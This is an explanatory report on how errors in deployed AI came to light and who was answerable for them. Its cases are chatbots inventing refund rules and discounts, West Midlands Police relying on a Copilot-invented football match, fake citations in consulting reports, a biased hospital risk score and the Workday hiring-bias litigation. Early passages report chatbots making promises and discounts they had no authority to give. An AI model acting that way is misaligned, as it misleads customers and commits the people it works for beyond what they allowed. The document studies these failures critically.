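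The difference in speed probably has more to do with the customers than with the companies. Many programmers had the same problem in the same week and already used the same websites. Bereaved passengers rarely meet one another, so most would have had only their own case to go on. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for 15 months. Passengers who accepted the refusal, or who believed the chatbot and never checked, would not appear in the record.

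*The Bot Gave Away the Store* briefly describes a less well-documented case in which a shop's chatbot generated a code for an 80% discount that it had no authority to give. The ordering system rejected the code, but the customer placed a large order anyway, with the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. An ordering system can catch an invented discount code by looking it up in a database, but a company has to build a separate check to catch an invented refund rule.

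Air Canada could have put common questions to the chatbot and compared the answers with its policy pages, without having to guess the fault in advance. Anysphere could have asked its bot how many devices a subscription covered, an obvious question since customers kept asking it, but it would first have had to decide on the correct answer.

### What a disclaimer does

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is mainly relevant to whether a customer's reliance on it was reasonable, which is one of the points Moffatt had to prove. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in National Magazine, asks whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI that you know can be unreliable. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not rule on any such notice, so the case did not settle this question. Another lawyer, Brent Arnold, told CTV News that a company would have to state very visibly that it took no responsibility for the chatbot's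 information, and that customers would then have little reason to use it. Blanchard and colleagues find only weak and mixed evidence that general warnings change people's behaviour.

Courts elsewhere have reached different results. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a case in Hangzhou, China, in which a general-purpose chatbot gave the wrong location for a university campus and offered the user 100,000 yuan if it proved mistaken. The court held that an AI cannot make a legally binding offer, and that the developer had met its obligations through its user agreement and its warnings about inaccuracy. But in the Munich case, DW reports, the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. They found that nothing indicated to readers that the summary might be unreliable.

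*Moffatt* is probably the better guide for customer-service bots. In the Hangzhou case, the user could check the answer with the university, which the developer did not run. An airline writes its own refund rules, so its customers have no higher authority to consult. The false claims in the Munich case were about the plaintiffs, who were not users of the tool, so a user agreement would have been a weak defence.

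A chatbot's promise may also bind a company, because a company can be bound by a representative who only appears to have authority. In an undated case reported in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, a warranty company's bot agreed to pay a customer $3,000 for an air conditioner. The company refused, and paid only after a reporter contacted it. Katie Hass, Utah's consumer-protection director, told KSL that a bot can represent a company in most circumstances. No court ruled on the promise, and publicity may have influenced the company's decision to pay more than the law did.

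A deployer might try to recover its losses from the supplier. National Magazine quotes lawyers who expect the supplier to reply that the deployer trained the bot badly, much as a staffing agency might blame an employer for a temp's poor work. Canadian law had also not settled whether a supplier owes a duty of care to a customer it has no contract with. Until courts decide, the customer's clearest claim is against the deployer.

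## Invented facts in signed reports: West Midlands Police, Deloitte, EY and KPMG

When employees use AI to prepare a report, someone can check the output before the organisation signs it, whereas a customer-service bot sends its answer straight to the customer. In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, missed several chances to check and told a public safety panel about a football match that never took place. The consulting firms Deloitte, EY and KPMG have had similar trouble with references in their reports.

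### The match against West Ham

Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The police expected large protests and saw a risk of disorder. They advised the city's safety advisory group, a forum of local officials and other bodies that considers the safety of public events.

On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. According to Guildford (2026), a letter to MPs from Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, the answer was emailed to the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, and went into his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented the answer to the first meeting of the operation's senior commanders. A written report for the advisory group's meeting on 24 October then included it, giving Maccabi's last UK match as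 one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the chief inspector of constabulary's 14 January letter to the home secretary, lists eight inaccuracies in that report, including the match. The other seven concerned Maccabi's visit to Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder around a match against Ajax.

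| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch police gave the figure as 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
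| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag pulled down; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently a member of a pro-Palestinian group |
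| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

### Why the invented match did not cause the ban

On 16 October, the advisory group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets, eight days before it considered the written report. Cooke's inspectors reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found that neither briefing was seriously inaccurate. These dates don't fit the common description of the affair as a fan ban based on an AI hallucination. Even the police watchdog, in its August 2026 update, said the later report had "underpinned the decision".

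The report affected what happened next. After public criticism of the ban, the group's chair asked for a written account of the evidence and promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The ban remained in place.

The reference to the invented match was also a weak argument for keeping fans out, since it mentioned only that a game had taken place. When the intelligence manager ran the search, the force was still planning to admit Maccabi's supporters. It changed its position after 1 October, when one of its chief inspectors spoke to Dutch commanders about Amsterdam.

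However, AI may have influenced the decision in another way. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. Some of these claims were in a letter that the gold commander, who set the operation's strategy, sent to the advisory group on 10 October, before the ban. According to the letter, "people were thrown into the river" and the disorder was aimed at Muslim communities.

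The committee does not identify which of the letter's claims came from AI. Guildford had attributed the force's account of Amsterdam to the Dutch commanders. Nobody recorded the conversation with them, and the chief inspector disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. We can therefore safely say that the invented match did not cause the ban, but we cannot rule out that AI played a part in it.

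### Two denials and a correction

The force's report leaked, and on 23 November The Sunday Times reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. On 1 December Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham claim was "completely wrong". He blamed "social media scraping" and said the error had made no material difference to the document. When an MP suggested that the force had done an AI search, he replied, "No, not at all."

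Guildford returned on 6 January and told the Home Affairs Committee, "We do not use AI." This time he said an officer had found nothing in the national football policing database and had then googled the question. The chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, and Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search. Mike O'Hara, an assistant chief constable, added that "AI was not used".

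Guildford says he learned about Copilot on 9 January, and he wrote to correct the record three days later. Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* quotes his "profound apology". By then one of the force's staff had told the inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination".

The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. The committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

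The false match had been in circulation for 87 days when Guildford publicly admitted the error, and for 129 days when he named its cause. Discovery took at most 87 days, since someone may have spotted the error before the hearing. In the six weeks between the two statements, the force knew that the claim was false but gave the wrong explanation for it.

Guildford retired later in January under heavy pressure to resign. The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reports that he received £57,800 when he left. His temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across the force "until further notice", according to The Jewish Chronicle. Green said the force would use AI again once it had guidelines and understood what had gone wrong.

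In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating five people. IOPC (2026) says there are indications that Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and that two other officers may have committed misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the October report. These allegations have not been proven and may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

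### What damaged trust in the force

The affair almost certainly damaged trust. Green acknowledged that the force had lost public confidence and that its relationship with the local Jewish community was "significantly damaged". *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026), by the force's head of internal audit, also notes an effect on public trust. But these are officials' judgments rather than before-and-after surveys, so they can't show how much harm each failure did.

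Some of the damage would have occurred even if Copilot had answered correctly. Before the ban, a representative of the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, warned the force that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. The force did not consult local Jewish representatives until after it had recommended the ban. Many Jewish residents later told the committee that they felt let down by the decision and by the failure to consult them.

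Cooke attributes much of the force's poor judgment to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. (This is different from an AI system's unequal treatment of groups.) Cooke thinks confirmation bias influenced both the force's recommendation and how strongly the force argued for it. Most of the inaccuracies in the table made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous than the evidence did. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or political interference had influenced the officers.

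Confirmation bias probably did more harm than the invented match. Without it, the force might not have recommended a ban, and the invented match would have been a minor embarrassment. Without the invented match, the report would still have exaggerated the events in Amsterdam.

The match still attracted a lot of attention, perhaps because it was easy to disprove, whereas what the Dutch commanders had said was disputed. Readers also use small errors to judge how carefully an author worked on everything else. One MP asked whether the fictitious match pointed to "something rotten" in the way the force had prepared its evidence. O'Hara said he didn't think so, and that work on this scale could always be improved. Guildford had already described the match as one element in a document of eight or nine pages. His description was fair, but neither answer gave MPs much reason to trust the rest of the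 document.

The denials also hurt the force. At the December hearing, Guildford asked MPs to accept a chief inspector's account of an unrecorded conversation, although the Dutch police publicly disputed it. Trusting him on this became harder when his statements about AI turned out to be wrong. A Commons statement on 14 January, published by Westminster Brief, listed his words to the committee among the force's misleading communications.

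The committee accepted that Guildford was sincere when he denied that the force had used AI. That clears him of lying, but it gives no assurance that senior officers knew how their staff had gathered the evidence. His denials may also have delayed the discovery of other errors, because a force that believes it did not use AI has no reason to look for other claims that came from AI. In this case there apparently were some.

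Guildford could have given a better answer on 1 December by saying that the match was false, that he did not yet know where it came from, and that he would ask the person who had supplied it. We cannot tell from one case how much trust that would have preserved, though experiments have tested how people respond to apologies.

### Counting bad citations in consulting reports

A consulting firm sells its research and judgment, so an invented reference casts doubt on its product. Deloitte faced this problem in Australia and Canada in 2025, and EY Canada and KPMG did in 2026. GPTZero, which exposed the errors in the EY and KPMG reports, sells tools for detecting AI-written text.

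GPTZero benefits when such errors make news, which gives it a reason to look for them and perhaps to overcount them. But anyone can check whether a reference is fake by searching for the work. A claim that AI wrote a passage is harder to verify, because it depends on the detector's accuracy. Failing to find a cited work doesn't prove that AI was involved, because people also garble references.

Published counts of the errors in EY's report differ, which can happen even when everyone has counted correctly. In a hypothetical report, 15 footnotes cite six works that do not exist, and another four cite real documents but have broken links. One reader could count six nonexistent works, another the 15 footnotes that cite them, and a third all 19 faulty footnotes.

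| What the reviewer counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Works that do not exist | 6 of 30, or 20% |
| Footnotes that cite those works | 15 of 50, or 30% |
| Those footnotes plus the broken links | 19 of 50, or 38% |

The third figure is almost twice the first, although both are for the same report. It also includes documents that have moved, without distinguishing them from documents that never existed. A reviewer who also checks whether the real sources support the text may get an even higher figure. The percentage is therefore not very useful for comparing firms unless each reviewer states what counted as an error and what the total was.

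### How a citation check works

A citation check asks three questions, and each takes more effort to answer than the last.

1. **Does the source exist?** The checker searches for the title, author and year in a library catalogue, a database of journal articles or the publisher's website. This catches works that someone made up. It can wrongly flag an obscure government paper that no database lists. It can also miss a fake if other authors have already copied the reference, because a search will then find mentions of it.
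2. **Does the link resolve?** Software can request each web address and record whether a page comes back. A broken link may only mean that a real document has moved. A working link may lead to a home page, or to a different article from the one cited.
3. **Does the source support the claim?** Someone has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence in the report. This takes the most time and some knowledge of the subject. It will not reveal that the source itself is wrong, or that the author left out other sources that disagree.

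The police report shows why the third question matters. Official Dutch reports on the disorder in Amsterdam existed, and the force had reviewed them, so a footnote to one would have satisfied the first two questions. A reader would have had to open the Dutch report to find that the person in the water was a Maccabi fan, or that "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers" rested on one assault on one driver.

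Numbers need the same care. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Guildford told MPs that the figure in the report was a "professional assumption" about how many officers Amsterdam would have needed over several days. If the number came from the commanders, the force attached it to the wrong event, and if it was an estimate, the report should have said so.

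Even a perfect citation check covers only the claims that have citations. A checker can't test an unsourced sentence about a football match without first asking the author where the information came from. The check also doesn't test whether the evidence was selected fairly. Cooke criticised the force for a lack of balance as well as for false statements, and a report can be unbalanced even if all its citations are accurate.

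The first two checks are quick enough to apply to every reference. At two minutes per reference, they would take a little over three hours for a report with 100 references. If the third check takes 15 minutes per reference, it would take 25 hours for the same report, so a reviewer may prefer to check a sample.

Like tests before launch, a small sample will probably catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 10 of 100 references are bad, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one. If only two are bad, the chance falls to 36%. Checking every claim that could affect the decision is a better way to find a single invented fact.

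### Why nobody checked the match

The force could have found the error in minutes by asking West Ham or checking its past fixtures. An MP asked Guildford why the force had not spoken to London's Metropolitan Police about the match. He replied that he believed it was because that information was irrelevant. The error may well have survived for that reason, since people rarely check a background detail that doesn't seem to affect the decision, but the force could also have left such a detail out.

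The national lead for football policing told MPs that the football database held no record of Maccabi playing in the UK. This did not prove that there had been no matches, because the club had played in England before and officers file reports only when there is something to note. But the lack of a record was a reason to be more careful with an answer from another source.

Cooke found that some material in the October report had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure. The intelligence bronze commander, the officer responsible for collecting and assessing information for the operation, did not help prepare the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on.

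Following that procedure might have caught the exaggerations about Amsterdam, but it is less certain that it would have caught the invented match. The intelligence manager had run the Copilot search and presented the result to commanders, so an intelligence review could have sent the claim back to the manager or to colleagues the manager had already told. A review is useful only if the reviewer checks the claim against an independent source, not just an earlier police document.

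By late October the claim had appeared in an email, a tactical plan and a briefing. All three went back to one search, but they could look like separate sources, which probably made the claim seem more reliable. Guildford and O'Hara did not know that the search had involved AI. The committee saw evidence that this use of Copilot was unauthorised. If so, it was misuse as well as hallucination, and the person responsible had a reason not to mention it.

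Reviewers outside the force did not stop the claim either. Guildford told MPs that the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, had reviewed the force's intelligence and supported its decisions. But that review is dated 21 October, before the written report was finished. The advisory group could have questioned the report, but the committee found that the group did not challenge the police enough. The group had been set up to hear expert advice on safety, and its members may have been reluctant to second-guess the police.

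Routine audits were unlikely to catch invented facts because they check procedures, not individual facts. Joyce found recurring weaknesses in the force's record keeping and in managers' quality reviews, both of which contributed to this case. Yet her overall rating for the year was "reasonable assurance", the second-highest of four. Her team had not audited the Maccabi operation itself, although she took the outside reviews into account.

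The inspectorate published its full report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommends that chief constables put strong quality checks around any intelligence that staff produce with AI. It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI, and that a person always verify the output.

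A declaration would help a reviewer decide where to look first. But it depends on staff admitting what they did, which they may not do if the use was unauthorised, and on that information reaching whoever signs the report. Requiring a source for every factual claim would depend less on staff being candid. Whoever wrote the West Ham sentence would have had to look for a match report or fixture list, and none existed.

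## Bias found after years of use: a hospital risk score and Workday's hiring software

Finding bias requires comparing many decisions, whereas anyone can look up a single fact, such as whether a football match took place. US hospitals used a risk score that understated how ill Black patients were, and the problem became widely known only when researchers compared the scores with medical records. Since 2023, job applicants have been trying to prove that hiring software from Workday, a large American supplier of personnel systems, is also biased, but no court has found that it is.

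### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to rank patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used score at a large academic hospital. It used records from 2013 to 2015 for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3% for its programme.

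The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost seemed a sensible stand-in for need, since sick people's care tends to cost more and insurers already record the amounts. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Those with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs.

At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. If two patients each need $10,000 of care but one receives only $8,000 of it, a perfect forecast of cost will rank that patient lower. Making the forecast more accurate would therefore not remove the bias.

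A supplier that compared predicted costs with actual costs would not have found the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had scores, diagnoses and laboratory results for the same people. Diagnoses, like costs, can understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood pressure and blood-sugar readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%. A real score could not achieve this, because it can only estimate the illnesses used in the simulation. The researchers therefore also trained new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group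 when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The supplier then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. In October 2019 New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, demanding that it address the problem. In 2024 the federal health department adopted a rule requiring providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. Patients cannot learn from the letter or the rule whether a particular hospital still ranks people by cost.

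The bias was present at least four years before the study was published. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure its effect on patients' trust. That effect may have been small at first, because patients who missed out had no reason to suspect that a score was involved.

### What the applicants allege

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's software, and was rejected every time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

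The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing staff what a desirable applicant looks like. If so, the software would be using similarity to those staff as a stand-in for ability, a fault like the one in the hospital score. Workday disputes the allegation.

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case now depends on whether there was a disparate impact. The plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

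Lin also had to decide whether anyone could sue a software supplier for its customers' hiring. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she held that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent if they had delegated advancing and rejecting applicants to its software.

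### How one complaint grew to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim. In a collective action like this one, people have to opt in, whereas a class action normally covers everyone who fits its definition. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To belong, an applicant must meet three conditions:

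1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

Candidate Skills Match, the best-documented of the tools, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but Lin left the parties to work out where to draw the line. She excluded applicants whom the software had filtered using only the employer's own criteria, reasoning that Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet.

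At this stage Lin needed only substantial allegations that the applicants had faced a common policy, and the first result of her ruling was that they would be notified of the case. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. In July 2025 she also refused to exclude applicants screened by technology that Workday had recently acquired, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

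Workday then argued that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Law360 reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

The June 2026 decision mainly determined which claims could continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Lin let the plaintiffs proceed under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. She also kept a claim that the software infers disability from signs such as medical leave. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes that Workday had disputed only whether the plaintiff could add these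 allegations, not whether they were sufficient. Lin dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans on procedural grounds.

Lin had not ruled on whether the case could go ahead as a class action, though ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* presented this decision as approval for one. The plaintiffs applied for class certification on 14 September, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the application and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

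### Workday's defence

Workday's *Trust by Design* says the company's AI does not make hiring decisions and was not designed to reject candidates automatically. Customers control how they use it, and recruiters decide what to do with the results. The company says it does not design its tools to identify protected characteristics or train them on such characteristics. It also cites outside certification of how it manages AI and says there is no evidence that its technology harms protected groups.

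Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises the November filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The plaintiffs are challenging three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them separately. It therefore argues that a court would have to examine the hiring decisions job by job.

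Workday's strongest argument against the collective is that, for the vast majority of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Someone can apply through a Workday page at an employer that has switched the AI off. A quick rejection doesn't show that the AI scored someone either, since an employer could automatically turn down anyone who lacks a required licence.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence both at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This weakens repeated rejection as evidence of bias, but it doesn't show that the features are fair. People who join a case about rejection will mostly report rejection, whichever employers they applied to. A better test would measure the gap between how often older and younger applicants advance at employers that use the features, and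 compare it with the gap at similar employers that don't.

The argument that the tools do not use protected traits is weaker, because the hospital score did not use race and was still biased. A hiring model could likewise infer age from a graduation year or the length of a career, even without a field for age. Certification doesn't rule out bias either, because a company can have sound procedures for managing AI and still sell a tool that puts one group at a disadvantage.

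Human control matters, but the software's scores can still affect decisions. A recruiter with 500 applications may open only those marked "strong" or "good". Lin made a similar point when she wrote that software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. Neither side's general description of the software can establish how often recruiters follow the scores.

The public record contains little statistical evidence. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the plaintiffs' expert had provided no age statistics for the age claim almost four years after Mobley sued. Bot Mutiny notes that Workday's filings do not give the number of applicants the software rejected.

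### Why an applicant can't see bias

A hundred rejections are weak evidence of bias unless we know how often applications succeed overall. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance and the outcomes were independent, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would receive no offer. Among a million such people, nearly 400 would be rejected every time, as Mobley was, even without any bias.

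Real chances vary with the job and the applicant, so the true number could be much higher or lower. But the calculation shows why the case depends on comparing groups.

The usual comparison is the adverse-impact ratio. If 30% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones advance, the ratio for older applicants is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, which is below the customary threshold of 0.8. The threshold comes from 1978 federal guidelines that did not cover age discrimination, though analysts can calculate the ratio for any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but a higher one does not prove that a tool is fair.

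Small samples produce unreliable ratios. Suppose three of ten older applicants and five of ten younger applicants advance. The ratio is again 0.6, but if everyone had a 40% chance, a gap of two or more people would appear about half the time. With 100 people in each group, the equivalent gap of 20 or more would appear less than 1% of the time. Repeated applications from one person are also not independent, and some of the Workday plaintiffs sent hundreds each.

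The ratio can also look acceptable when rejection rates differ widely. If 90% of older and 98% of younger applicants pass a first screen, the ratio is an acceptable 0.92, although the screen rejects older applicants five times as often. A process can also have an unacceptable ratio overall when the ratio at each stage is acceptable. With a ratio of 0.85 at each of three stages, the overall ratio is about 0.61.

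The data may not include age. Lin suggested estimating it from details such as graduation year, but people graduate at different ages, so this method can put some of them in the wrong age group. Random mistakes of this kind make a real gap look smaller. If the two groups are the same size and a fifth of each is put in the wrong one, the 30% and 50% in the first example would appear as 34% and 46%, and the ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.74.

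### How job mix and pooling mislead

Even a large and accurate sample can suggest bias where there is none. In the first half of the table, a tool treats older and younger applicants the same within each job, but older people apply more often for the harder job to get. In the second half, two employers' results cancel out when combined.

| Where people applied | Older applicants who advance | Younger applicants who advance | Older rate divided by younger rate |
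|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 15 of 25 (60%) | 45 of 75 (60%) | 1.0 |
| Analyst job | 15 of 75 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 1.0 |
| **Both jobs together** | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Employer A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1.7 |
| **Both employers together** | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.0 |

An analyst can deal with the first problem by comparing people who applied for the same job and then combining the results. To do this, the analyst needs to know which job each person applied for and, ideally, who met its requirements. The second problem has no purely statistical solution. Employer A's older applicants are at a disadvantage even though the combined figure looks perfect, so the analyst has to report each employer's results as well as the combined figure.

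Workday argued that a tool's effect could vary with each employer's existing workforce, so a single case covering everyone would be inappropriate. Lin answered that some parts of a large organisation usually show less disparity than others, or none, and that plaintiffs can still use statistics to prove the net effect of a common policy. She cited a case about promotions at Costco, in which the court was not persuaded by the company's region-by-region figures.

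Her reasoning depends on a single policy. If the three features came from different companies and learned from different data, an average across all of them might not describe any of them well. Analyzing each feature separately, and only for employers that had switched it on, would be more informative, but it would require records that no single party seems to have.

### Who holds the evidence

| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
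|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Their own application, the rejection and its timing | The score, whether the AI was on, and how other people fared |
| Employer | Its own applicants and decisions, and the scores it received | Other employers' results, the training data and the supplier's tests |
| Supplier | The model, its own tests, and which customers enabled a feature | Customers' confidential applicant data, unless a contract or court allows it |
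| Auditor | Whatever data the client provides | Applications and decisions missing from those data |
| Court | What the parties and other companies hand over | Privileged tests, and data that nobody collected |

In May 2025 Lin expected that Workday could probably retrieve the data needed to notify applicants, because its contracts made an exception for court orders. But on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that the plaintiffs could not make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the exception did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. Meanwhile, some employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to get the data from Workday.

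The plaintiffs' lawyers bear some responsibility for the gap. Workday gave them a customer list in October 2025, but by January they had not subpoenaed any of those customers. Lin said the evidence indicated the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reports.

Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data from Workday's own bias tests. The company had shown that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had waived the privilege by mentioning bias testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler held that saying the tests existed was not enough to waive it.

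A month later, Workday told ITPro that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups". That may be true, but applicants cannot check it. One argument for privilege is that a company may decide not to test if it fears having to hand over bad results. But the ruling gives suppliers a reason to run their tests through lawyers and keep the results private. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises employers, recommend doing so.

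The plaintiffs did obtain an order for the workforce reports Workday files with the government, because the company uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. These reports are a limited substitute, since they mostly describe the people a company employs, not those it turned down. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), Beeler nevertheless noted that imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value".

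An employer is often in the best position to spot a problem in its own hiring, because it can link scores to applicants and decisions. CDF Labor Law advises employers to secure rights to their scoring data and to the supplier's bias tests before signing a contract. It warns that if an employer doesn't keep the data, a regulator or plaintiff may be able to infer that the missing results were bad. Employers can also routinely track results by group.

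There is no before-and-after measure of trust in Workday. ITPro cites a Pew survey in which two-thirds of Americans did not want to apply for a job where AI helped make hiring decisions, but the survey was about AI hiring in general. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Applicants have less choice than those customers, because they must use the software to apply to an employer that requires it, even if they distrust it.

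### What New York City's bias audits can show

New York City tried to make some of this evidence public. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The audits report adverse-impact ratios by sex and race or ethnicity, including combinations such as Black women. They do not have to cover age or disability, so an employer could comply without publishing any evidence relevant to the age discrimination claim that more than 15,000 Workday applicants have joined.

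The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, although other laws may still make it liable for discrimination. The city's rules cover only tools that are the sole factor in a decision, count more than any other factor or overrule a human decision. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several could conclude that it needs no audit.

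For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above it. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the ratio is 0.25. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found a tool can pass an audit on its overall figures and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

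Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit judged it "ineffective" from July 2023 to June 2025, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. City staff had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits superficially. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's own review had found one. The responsible city department has agreed to carry out most of the audit's recommendations.

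The comptroller assessed the city's enforcement, not the accuracy of the bias audits. The report suggests that the number of published audits is not a reliable measure of how many employers should have one. Complaints are also a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because applicants often don't know that a tool scored them.

Federal support for such lawsuits has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in the case and cited its own guidance on AI, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that this guidance was later deleted. Under an April 2025 executive order, agencies must give disparate-impact cases lower priority, though private plaintiffs can still bring them.

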